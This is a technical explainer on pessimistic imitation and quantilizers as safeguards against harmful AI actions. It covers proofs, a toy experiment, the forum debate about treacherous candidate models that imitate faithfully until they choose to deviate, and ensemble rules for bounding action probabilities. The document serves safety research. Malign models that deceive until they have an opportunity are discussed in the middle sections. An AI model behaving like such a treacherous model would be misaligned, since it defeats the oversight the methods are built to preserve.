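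The proof follows the inverse of the true demonstrator's posterior weight, which starts at $1/w_0$. When the demonstrator takes action $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies this inverse by $\bar p(a)/p(a)$, where $\bar p$ is the posterior mean. The demonstrator takes $a$ with probability $p(a)$, so the average multiplier is

$$\sum_{a:\,p(a)>0} p(a)\,\frac{\bar p(a)}{p(a)} = \sum_{a:\,p(a)>0} \bar p(a) \le 1.$$

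The inverse of the true demonstrator's weight therefore never rises on average. A non-negative quantity with this property has at most an $\alpha/w_0$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ from a start of $1/w_0$. Until it does, the true demonstrator's weight stays above $\alpha$, which keeps the demonstrator in the top set. If $\alpha$ is a hundredth of $w_0$, the chance that the true demonstrator ever leaves the top set is at most 1%.

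The proof holds however the system picks its own actions, including when a selector replaces plain sampling, because those actions don't change the weights. It would fail if the system counted the selector's choices as demonstrations. A selector that kept choosing actions that are likely under a false candidate would then raise that candidate's weight, and could push the true demonstrator out of the top set.

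### What a selector gains

Suppose a quantilizer goes down the list of actions from the highest score, adding up $\underline{p}(a)$ until the total reaches $q$. It takes each action with probability at most $\underline{p}(a)/q$, which is at most $p(a)/q$. For the hidden harm $c(a)$, Taylor's argument then gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The right-hand side of the inequality now depends on the real demonstrator, whatever the false candidates predict. The inequality also holds regardless of the covariance between human choices and hidden harm, because it uses the true $p$ and the true $c$ together. As long as the true demonstrator is in the top set, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the demonstrator's.

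Let $Z = 1 - \theta$ be the total of the pessimistic probabilities. If $Z$ is less than $q$, the quantilizer runs out of actions before it reaches $q$, so it abstains with probability $1 - Z/q$.

A developer might prefer a system that always acts, and so divide every pessimistic probability by $Z$ to make them add up to one. The quantilizer then takes the top fraction $q$ of the rescaled distribution, and the bound becomes

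$$Q(a) \le \frac{\underline{p}(a)}{qZ} \le \frac{p(a)}{qZ}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, rescaling raises the factor from 10 to only 12.5 when $Z = 0.8$, but to 1,000 when $Z = 0.01$. $Z$ is small when the credible candidates disagree strongly, so rescaling weakens the guarantee most where uncertainty about the demonstrator is greatest. If $Z$ is zero, no probability remains to rescale.

The system can avoid this loss by first asking the demonstrator with probability $1 - Z$ and using the rescaled quantilizer otherwise. It then chooses action $a$ by itself with probability at most $Z \times \underline{p}(a)/(qZ) = \underline{p}(a)/q$. The demonstrator's answers add at most $(1-Z)\,p(a)$, so the total is at most $(1/q + 1 - Z)\,p(a)$. This version may also ask whenever there is disagreement, so it keeps learning, whereas a quantilizer that asks only when $Z$ falls below $q$ could leave a disagreement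 unresolved indefinitely.

KL regularization gains in the same way, as Cohen and colleagues show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Replacing $p$ by something no larger can only increase the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\underline{p}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\underline{p}(a)} \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

Their Theorem 4 shows that if a policy's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is within a given budget, its divergence from the true demonstrator is within the same budget. The result holds for whole sequences of actions, provided the true demonstrator stays in the top set throughout. If the demonstrator would never take an action, no policy with a finite divergence from the pessimistic imitator takes it either.

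The missing probability makes this budget harder to meet. Since the pessimistic probabilities add up to only $Z$, a policy that always acts has a divergence of at least $\log(1/Z)$ at each step. With $Z = 0.8$, that is 0.22 nats per step and 57 nats over 256 decisions, nearly three times the larger budget in the Mixtral experiment. Rescaling the probabilities would remove this minimum from the measured divergence, but the true divergence could then exceed the budget by up to $\log(1/Z)$ per step. Cohen and colleagues instead let the policy decline to act. They suggest that a developer could give interrupted runs a utility of zero, so that the policy acts whenever its budget allows. They also suggest that the system should ideally ask a human whenever it declines.

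In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a filter for dangerous actions that uses the highest plausible probability of harm, rather than a lowest plausible probability. If the true theory of the world is among the plausible ones, the true risk can't be higher than the highest estimate under any of them. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The highest estimate on the committee is always at least as high as the correct one, but a majority vote might underestimate the risk. The filter needs data about which outcomes are harmful, which they leave to future work to collect. The pessimistic imitator needs only demonstrations, because it relies on the demonstrator to avoid harm.

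### How often it has to ask

A system that always asked the demonstrator would be perfectly faithful and save no work. Theorem 1 of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore limits the asking. If $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w_0} + 12\right).$$

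Since the infinite sum is finite, the probability of asking must fall towards zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if $\theta_t$ falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes have a finite sum but the probabilities don't. The theorem implies that the average probability of asking over the first $t$ steps is at most $(s/t)^{1/3}$.

The cubes and the powers of $\alpha$ come from the proof method. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda first show that a weighted average of the $n$ highest-ranked candidates converges to the true demonstrator, with a total expected squared error of at most $6/w_0 + 3$. They then recover the $n$th candidate's predictions by comparing the averages for $n$ and $n-1$ candidates. This can magnify the squared error by a factor proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, and the top set can contain up to $1/\alpha$ candidates, which gives $\alpha^{-3}$. These errors appear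 in the data only when the demonstrator acts, which happens with probability $\theta_t$, so the squared disagreement gains another factor of $\theta_t$ and becomes a cube. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a better proof could reduce the dependence on $\alpha$.

The paper also tests the imitator on a toy problem. A travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients, specifying four yes-or-no features each time: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a setting that looks good on Instagram. For each client and each feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A candidate model is a list of twelve such probabilities, so there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, candidates, and one of them is exactly right. Clients quit when the recommendations they have received make some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the one they want.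 A client who insists on a Michelin star therefore quits the first time a recommendation lacks one.

With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit in any run. The clients need a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 times, so the employee still made roughly 4% of the recommendations.

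In the run that the paper shows in detail, the imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. For one client, the leading candidate gave a combination of features a probability of 22%. The imitator used 11% because the top set still contained a candidate that gave this lower probability, even though that candidate had only about one four-millionth of the leader's weight.

The toy problem shows that the rule can work without constant supervision when its assumptions hold exactly. It doesn't test rare actions, because each combination of features has a probability of either zero or at least 1/81 under the true model. It also doesn't test selection for high scores, because the imitator only sampled from its pessimistic probabilities.

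The results are far better than the theorem promises. There are 17 possible actions, counting the one for steps when no client needs anything. If all candidates start with equal weight, the bound is

$$s = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2 \times 10^{50}.$$

A system that asked at all 32,768 steps would score only 32,768 on the same measure, so the theorem doesn't rule out constant asking until the system has run for more than $10^{50}$ steps. It shows that asking eventually dies away but gives no useful estimate of how soon.

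### Long sequences of actions

Theorem 5 extends the protection from single actions to whole histories. Let $B$ be any bad event in the first $t$ steps, and $P_d(B)$ its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let $P_i(B, E)$ be the probability, when the imitator runs instead, that $B$ happens and the true demonstrator is always in the top set. Then

$$P_i(B, E) \;\le\; \frac{t^2 s}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d(B)} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}}.$$

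The theorem requires a fair environment and a fair demonstrator, meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an earlier action. A client who rejects any recommendation from a machine would violate this condition. The bound goes to zero as $P_d(B)$ does, but only about as fast as one over the cube of a logarithm. In the toy problem, the bound falls below one only if the demonstrator's probability of $B$ is less than about 1 in $10^{2.7 \times 10^{19}}$.

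A cruder argument gives a far smaller bound here than Theorem 5. The imitator takes an action by its own choice with probability at most $p(a)$, and the demonstrator, when asked, takes it with a further probability of $\theta\,p(a)$. The action's total probability is thus at most $(1+\theta)\,p(a)$. Even if $\theta$ were always 1, the probability of a history could at most double at each step, and so grow by a factor of at most $2^{32{,}768}$, or about $10^{9{,}864}$, over the whole toy problem. This bound is still too large to be useful in practice. With these settings, Theorem 5 becomes the stronger of the two only after more than $10^{50}$ steps.

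The guarantee for a single decision is much stronger than either of these. It has no large constants, and the multiplier $1 + \theta$ is close to 1 when the credible candidates nearly agree.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these theorems require the true demonstrator to be on the list of candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this. In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen still required the true environment to be among the models their agent considers.

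If the true demonstrator isn't among the candidates, the imitator can fail without any warning. Bengio and colleagues point out that in this case, when the data are independent samples, the posterior settles on the candidates with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Ordinary training minimizes the same divergence, so the best candidates might all give X a probability of $10^{-4}$ even though people almost never take it. The minimum is then also $10^{-4}$, so the system almost never asks, and the selector finds X as easily as it would with a single imitator.

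The parameter $\alpha$ is also hard to set, because it should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than the true demonstrator's prior weight, $w_0$, which nobody knows. If $\alpha$ is larger than $w_0$, Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. If it is much smaller, the top set can include many implausible candidates, and the system queries the demonstrator more than it needs to. Even with a well-chosen $\alpha$, the theoretical bound on querying can be very large, since it grows as $1/w_0^4$ when $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w_0$. Under a prior based on program length, a demonstrator whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long starts with a weight of about $10^{-301}$, so $\alpha$ would have to be smaller still. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating the weight.

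They suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This works well if the candidates disagree early. If half of the remaining weight is on false candidates that predict the wrong action, a single demonstration nearly doubles the weight of the true one. It works badly if many candidates are each wrong at only one step, and that step is different for each, because each demonstration then removes only one of them. Early demonstrations also can't remove a false candidate that predicts the demonstrator correctly until some event that hasn't happened yet.

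### How many questions an adversarial list can force

Cohen presented an early version of the work in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety. The inner alignment problem here is that a learning procedure may pick a model with goals of its own, which predicts well until it has an opportunity to do damage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a case in which the number of questions becomes enormous.

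Suppose there are $N$ candidates, only one of them right, and $N$ decisions to make. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all $N - 1$ false candidates predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, one false candidate predicts the wrong action and the rest predict correctly. Every decision therefore looks like a large majority against one candidate. A safe system can't tell when the majority is catastrophically wrong, so it has to ask every time until that decision has passed. If the dangerous decision comes last, the system asks about $N$ times.

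With equal prior weights, $N$ is $1/w_0$. Christiano guessed that the weight of a correct model of a human could be less than 1 in $2^{10^{14}}$, which would make it impossible to ask this many questions. Averaging over the posterior needs only about $\log(1/w_0)$ errors to find the truth, but one of those errors could be catastrophic. Cohen accepted that the dependence on $1/w_0$ is real and noted that the proven bound is worse. But in the toy problem, the candidates disagree all the time, so each answer removes many of them, and a few hundred questions are enough for half a million candidates.

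Cohen argued that real situations would mostly resemble the toy problem at first. Almost any paragraph of text rules out at least half of the more heavily weighted wrong models, so the early questions would remove them quickly. The remaining models would be those that predict correctly until they choose to deviate. The number of further questions needed would then depend on the total weight of those models relative to that of the correct model.

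Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the forum, sketched an algorithm with about this much overhead. According to the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, it assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic and chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. It also assumes that the correct candidate has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, so the system discards every candidate below that. The remaining assumptions are that malign candidates have a combined prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, that any predictor built without them is safe, and that asking the demonstrator is safe.

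Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the prior weights of the surviving candidates that predict 0 and 1.

- If $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$ by more than $\varepsilon$, or no surviving candidate predicts 1, the system chooses 0.
- If $p_1$ exceeds $p_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$, or no surviving candidate predicts 0, it chooses 1.
- Otherwise it asks, and removes every candidate that predicted wrongly.

Malign candidates can shift the comparison by at most $\varepsilon$, so if the margin is larger than that, the other candidates favour the same action. The system asks only when the two sides are nearly balanced. While the surviving weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each answer removes about half of it, so roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions reduce it to about $\varepsilon$. Each remaining candidate has a weight of at least $\delta$, and every further question removes at least one candidate, so there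 are at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ more questions. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the total is around 1,020 questions instead of up to a billion.

Kosoy's algorithm asks fewer questions because it drops the minimum rule. A small group of dissenting candidates can no longer stop it from acting, so its safety depends on the assumed limit on malign weight. In Christiano's example, nearly all of the weight is on dangerous candidates, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the algorithm does not reduce the number of questions.

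Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the question for deterministic humans, and expected an overhead of about $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ when the human's behaviour is partly random. He was still unsure whether $\varepsilon/\delta$ is small enough, and gave significant probability to its being $2^{100}$ or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising for the honest version to need 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen expected the honest model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. Christiano answered that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. Neither had a proof, and the answer depends on both the prior and the demonstrator.

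Non-Bayesian methods face the same problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and must avoid irreversible mistakes. They prove that, without further restrictions on the mentor, any algorithm whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They also give an algorithm for which both the rate of asking and the total shortfall relative to the mentor go to zero. It requires that the mentor's policy come from a class that is learnable in the standard theory, and that an action the mentor takes in one situation be nearly as safe in similar ones. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rely on the true demonstrator's prior weight, and their imitator asks more questions when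 that weight is small.

### Computing the minimum

The pessimistic imitator is computable if the list contains only programs that run in linear time, but it may still be impractical, because the number of possible programs doubles with each additional bit of length and the system has to track a weight for every one that might matter. The toy problem avoids this because its posterior splits into twelve independent parts with three options each, but no such shortcut is known for models of human behaviour.

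In the forum discussion, Kosoy suggested replacing the highest-ranked candidates with a population of neural networks trained from random starting points, possibly with added noise. Evan Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process are likely to be highly correlated. Cohen and colleagues ran no experiments with a pessimistic imitator because nobody yet knows how to approximate one with a reasonable amount of computation. They think an ensemble might be a step toward such an approximation. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant peaks of the posterior.

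## How is a lower confidence bound computed from an ensemble of imitators?

An ensemble replaces the list of all candidate models with a few that a developer can train. The developer trains perhaps five imitators on the same demonstrations, computes the probability each assigns to an action, and combines the five probabilities into one deliberately low estimate. The result depends heavily on how the developer trained the imitators and on whether the penalty applies to probabilities or to their logarithms.

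### Training the members

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the standard recipe for training an ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Each network starts from its own random weights and trains separately on the full training set, in its own random order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the networks' predictions, and the recommended default is five networks. The networks end up different because many settings of the weights fit the data well, and the random start and order influence which one training reaches.

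The bootstrap is an older way to make members differ. Each member trains on a data set of the original size, drawn at random with replacement from the original. Such a sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks perform worse. The bootstrap also tends to rule out rare actions. If an action appears once in the demonstrations, there is only about a 10% chance that all five samples include it, so a rule that takes the lowest of the five probabilities will often discard an action that a person took.

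Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, can substitute for an ensemble and takes less compute because it needs only one network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on after training, run the network several times on the same input, and treat the varying outputs as draws from an approximate posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that duplicating the whole data set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The variation is therefore the same whether evidence was seen once or a thousand times, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates.

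Training five large language models from scratch is expensive, so developers often let ensemble members share most of their training. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions, to one frozen language model and treats them as posterior samples. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much sharing reduces disagreement between members. It quantifies disagreement as spread, the amount by which the loss of the pooled prediction falls below the members' average loss. In small character-level models, members that separated halfway through training had about 63% less spread than fully independent members. Extrapolating the trend gives an 82% reduction for members that share the first 90% of training. Pairs of LoRA adapters had a quarter to half the spread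 of fully trained pairs from the same late checkpoint, which by the fitted trend is roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of fully independent members.

### In what sense the members sample a posterior

Osband and colleagues prove that an ensemble can sample the posterior exactly for linear models with normally distributed noise and a normal prior. Each member trains on its own noisy copy of the data, with a penalty that pulls it towards its own random draw from the prior. For neural networks, they suggest a similar method that adds to each member a random network that stays fixed during training. Training then makes the members agree where there are data, but they tend to differ elsewhere. Without some such method, a bootstrap ensemble trained only on zero rewards may predict zero everywhere, with no disagreement. Imitators could likewise all make the same error when they extrapolate, and taking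 the lowest of their predictions wouldn't correct it.

*Deep Ensembles* (2019) offers a hypothesis for why random starts work well without this device. Different starts may lead to quite separate solutions that all fit the data, whereas the usual approximate Bayesian methods may explore only the area around one of them.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior learned from the data. The prior is chosen to make the observed data as probable as possible, so it puts all its weight on networks that fit the data as well as possible. Since those networks all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is one such posterior, with equal weight on each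 member.

The proof justifies averaging, but it doesn't extend the pessimistic imitator's guarantee to the ensemble. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the true demonstrator has positive prior weight, and a prior over only five networks gives zero weight to any other demonstrator.

A weaker guarantee would hold if the members were independent draws from a correct posterior. Given the data, the demonstrator's true probability for an action would then be one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the six numbers is equally likely to be the lowest, so the minimum of five members exceeds the true probability one time in six (ignoring ties). Reducing that to one in a thousand takes 999 members. The minimum is too high much less often when the uncertainty is mainly about whether people ever take the action. In the earlier example, 99% of the posterior weight was on candidates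 under which people never take X. The minimum of five draws is positive for X only if all five come from the other 1%, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

### The rules for combining them

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) computes a basic lower confidence bound by subtracting from an action's estimated reward a penalty that shrinks as observations of that action accumulate. Counts don't help with actions that never appear in the demonstrations, so ensemble methods base the penalty on disagreement among the ensemble's members. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) gives two examples, the minimum of the members' estimates and their mean minus one standard deviation. *GEM* (2026) uses the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation to choose among sampled actions. The members in those papers estimate how good an action is, but the same formulas apply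 when they estimate how likely the demonstrator is to take it.

Let $p_1(a),\dots,p_M(a)$ be the members' probabilities for action $a$. These probabilities have mean $\bar p$ and standard deviation $s$, and their natural logarithms have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Both standard deviations use $M$ as the divisor.

- The minimum is $\min_i p_i(a)$.
- A low quantile is a value near the bottom of the ranking, such as the second lowest of five.
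- The geometric mean is $\exp(m)$.
- The probability-scale bound is $\bar p - k s$, with negative results set to zero.
- The log-scale bound is $\exp(m - k\sigma)$.
- The WAIC score is $m - \sigma^2$, and $\exp(m-\sigma^2)$ turns it back into something comparable with a probability.

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) scored driving plans with an ensemble of imitators, using both the minimum and the geometric mean of the members' scores. A single member that gives an unjustifiably low score determines the minimum, so they suggest softer rules based on quantiles for such cases.

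The WAIC score is named after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistic that estimates how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) used the score to recognize images unlike those in the training set, with five models trained from different starts on the full data. The score subtracts the variance rather than the standard deviation, so it penalizes small disagreements between models very little and large ones severely. Unlike the log-scale bound, it also depends on the base of the logarithm.

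The logarithm matters because a selector magnifies ratios. An error of 0.0001 is negligible for an action with probability 0.3, but for an action that people take one time in a billion, it makes the estimate 100,000 times too high. Suppose five imitators give an ordinary action probabilities of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. The standard deviation is 0.07, which is hundreds of times larger than for any action that all five give a probability below 0.0005. On the log scale, the ordinary action's standard deviation is only 0.24, because the highest estimate is just twice the lowest.

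Some ways of combining an ensemble spread probability over a wider range of actions when the imitators disagree. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, merged several imitators into a single bell curve that widens when their average actions differ. This was intentional, because it lets a learning agent explore more where the imitators are unreliable. The merged curve would be dangerous as a base distribution for a selector, because merging an imitator that steers left with one that steers right again produces a bell curve centred on the obstacle.

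### Five imitators and action X

In the earlier example, the utility function ranks the harmful action X first, and a person would take it with probability $10^{-9}$. Five imitators assign it probabilities of $4.9\times10^{-4}$, $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-8}$. The table shows each rule's estimate, X's share of the selection with $q = 0.001$, and the factor by which the estimate exceeds the human probability.

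| Rule | Estimate for X | X's share of selections | Estimate ÷ human probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 10% | 100,000 |
| Geometric mean | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ | 1 in 730 | 1,400 |
| Second lowest of five | $10^{-7}$ | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Log-scale bound, $k=1$ | $3.3\times10^{-8}$ | 1 in 30,000 | 33 |
| Minimum | $10^{-8}$ | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Log-scale bound, $k=2$ | $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.8 |
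| WAIC score | $1.2\times10^{-12}$ | 1 in 800 million | 0.001 |
| Probability-scale bound, $k=1$ | negative, so 0 | never | 0 |
| True human probability | $10^{-9}$ | 1 in a million | 1 |

One member supplies 98% of the arithmetic mean. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same weakness in averaged reward models, where one member's overestimate is enough for a policy to exploit. The geometric mean removes most of the error. The minimum still makes X ten times too likely, because all five members overestimate its probability. If X does a million units of damage, a quantilizer using the minimum causes an expected 10 units per decision, compared with 100,000 for the arithmetic mean and 1 for the true human distribution.

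The probability-scale bound removes X entirely, but only because one estimate is far above the rest. It would also give zero to an action to which four members assign 0.001 and the fifth assigns 0.1, although every member estimates that people take that action at least once in a thousand times. The bound is also very sensitive to $k$. For X, it is $2.2\times10^{-5}$ at $k=0.4$, $2.8\times10^{-6}$ at $k=0.5$, and zero from about $k=0.51$ upwards.

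The log-scale bound is always positive and changes smoothly with $k$. With five members, $k=2$ guarantees a bound no higher than the minimum, because none of five numbers can lie more than two standard deviations from their mean. For $M$ members, the limit is $\sqrt{M-1}$ standard deviations. Under any rule that subtracts a standard deviation, raising one member's estimate can lower the bound. If the first imitator gave X ten times as much probability, the log-scale bound with $k=1$ would fall from $3.3\times10^{-8}$ to $2.4\times10^{-8}$. Raising an estimate never lowers the minimum or a quantile.

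These figures depend on how much the ensemble members differ. Subtracting one standard deviation on the log scale divides X by 42. Spread behaves like a variance, so losing 90% of it would shrink the standard deviation to about a third of its size. If the loss affected X equally, the factor would fall from 42 to about 3.

### Where the penalty enters the quantilizer

The most direct method is to reweight the base distribution. Let $b(a)$ be the lower bound from any of these rules, capped at the arithmetic mean. The cap is needed because a low quantile can exceed the mean when one estimate is far below the rest. The quantilizer then uses $b(a)$ in place of the pessimistic imitator's probabilities, taking each action with probability at most $b(a)/q$ and abstaining with the remaining probability. If $b(a)\le p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the demonstrator's true probability, the $1/q$ guarantee holds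 relative to the demonstrator. If the bound fails for some action, the guarantee for that action weakens by the factor in the last column of the table. The cap also ensures that the limit on each action's probability is never higher than it was with the average imitator.

Rescaling the bounds so that they add up to one can undo the penalty. If the imitators disagree about every action in an unfamiliar situation, and the rule cuts every probability by a factor of 3,000, the bounds add up to 1/3,000. Dividing by that total restores the arithmetic mean exactly, and X returns to $10^{-4}$. A rescaled bound penalizes an action only if the imitators disagree about it more than they do about the alternatives.

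Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the geometric means by their total, $Z$, to get a pooled distribution. Their formulas imply that the average KL divergence from this distribution to the members is exactly $-\log Z$. The missing probability, $1 - Z$, is therefore a measure of disagreement, which rescaling discards. When the divergence is 0.1 nats, $Z$ is 0.905, and a system that didn't rescale the geometric means could ask the demonstrator in the remaining 9.5% of cases.

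A second option is to filter. The system discards any action the imitators dispute too much and quantilizes the rest with their average probabilities. The threshold has to use ratios. X's standard deviation on the probability scale is only 0.0002, far below the ordinary action's 0.07, so a filter on that scale lenient enough to keep the ordinary action would keep X as well. On the log scale X's standard deviation is 3.7, fifteen times the ordinary action's. A filter that keeps only actions with $\bar p(a) \le c\,b(a)$ preserves a guarantee, since then

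$$Q(a) \le \frac{\bar p(a)}{q} \le \frac{c\,b(a)}{q} \le \frac{c\,p(a)}{q}$$

whenever the bound holds. With $c = 10$ the guarantee is ten times weaker than with reweighting, but the actions that survive keep their full probability. Here too the system has to leave the discarded probability unused. If a fraction $S$ of the probability survives and the system rescales it to one, the factor grows to $c/(qS)$.

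The third option is to subtract the penalty from the utility score, much as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance from a reward. The variance in that paper measures disagreement about the reward, not about what a person would do. A quantilizer with adjusted scores keeps its $1/q$ guarantee relative to the average imitator, because the guarantee holds for any utility function, but it gains no guarantee relative to the demonstrator. Suppose X scores 100, the ordinary action scores 10, and the penalty is 20 times the log-scale standard deviation. X falls to about 25 and the ordinary action to about 5, so X still ranks first and gets its full 10%. A multiplier of 30 would put X below the ordinary action. No fixed multiplier is safe, though, because nobody knows how wrong a utility score can be.

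With KL regularization, the best policy is proportional to the base probability times $\exp(U/\beta)$, so multiplying the base probability by $\exp(-k\sigma)$ is equivalent to subtracting $\beta k\sigma$ from the score $U$. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so they have to be rescaled unless the policy can refuse to act, an option Cohen and colleagues propose.

### A procedure for sampled candidates

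A system that writes text or plans movements can't list every possible action, but it can draw candidates. The following procedure applies the reweighted quantilizer to $N$ draws, where $qN$ is a whole number.

1. Pick one of the imitators at random and let it produce a complete candidate.
2. Have every imitator compute the candidate's probability, and work out the average $\bar p(a)$ and the lower bound $b(a)$.
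3. Keep the candidate with probability $b(a)/\bar p(a)$. Otherwise record the draw as empty.
4. After $N$ draws, sort them by utility score, with the empty draws last.
5. Pick one of the top $qN$ draws at random. If it is empty, abstain or ask the demonstrator.

Each draw produces a kept copy of action $a$ with probability $\bar p(a)\times b(a)/\bar p(a) = b(a)$, so $N$ draws produce $N b(a)$ kept copies on average. Each copy has at most a $1/(qN)$ chance of being the final choice, so the system takes $a$ with probability at most $b(a)/q$. This bound holds for any number of draws. With $q=0.001$ and five imitators, the system needs at least 1,000 draws and 5,000 probability calculations per decision.

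Step 5 must keep the number of eligible draws proportional to $N$. Best-of-$n$ selection always takes the top draw, which is equivalent to setting $q = 1/n$, so its guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. *GEM* similarly warns that picking the maximum magnifies errors in the scores, and more so as the number of candidates grows.

### Long sequences

The probability of a piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small disagreements at each token can add up to a large one over the whole text. Suppose the imitators' log probabilities differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of 256 tokens. If the differences are independent from token to token, the standard deviation for the whole text is 1.6, and subtracting it from the log probability divides the text's probability by about 5. If the same imitator is always the low one, the standard deviation is 25.6 and the factor is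 about $10^{11}$. The WAIC penalty, which is a variance, is 2.6 nats in the first case and 655 in the second. An ordinary long answer could then lose far more probability than X did, and the selector would tend to favour short answers.

Applying the minimum at every token is stricter than applying it once to the whole text. Suppose one imitator gives the next token probability 0.5, the other gives it 0.4, and they swap roles after every token. Over 256 tokens, both give the whole text the same probability, but the product of the token-by-token minima is lower by a factor of about $2.5\times10^{12}$. Both versions are valid lower bounds if one of the imitators is the true demonstrator. The token-level version can stop and ask in mid-sentence, but it may do so constantly. If each token leaves 2% of the probability for asking, only 0.6% of 256-token texts reach the end without a question.

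*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) examines the same choice for averages. A developer can average the members' probabilities for whole sequences or average them separately at each token. Only whole-sequence averaging, which step 1 of the procedure uses, is consistent with one unknown model having produced every token. Malinin and Gales also divide uncertainty by length to compare long outputs with short ones. That is reasonable for a filter that ranks candidates, but it would ruin a lower bound, because dividing a penalty of 25.6 by 256 tokens leaves 0.1, which hardly changes the text's estimated probability.

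### Truncation with a single model

A developer with only one imitator can still discard its least likely outputs. Many language-model systems do this at each token by setting small probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why it might recover the distribution that the model was trained to imitate. They assume that the model's distribution is a mixture,

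$$D(a) = \lambda\,p(a) + (1-\lambda)\,u(a),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution, $u$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is close to 1. Training encourages this smoothing because it punishes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates.

Under this assumption, a token that people never write gets its probability only from the smoothing. If $\lambda$ is at least 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and $u$ stays within 10% of uniform, that probability is at most $4.4\times10^{-6}$. People must therefore sometimes write any token whose probability is above this bound, and tokens below it are suspect.

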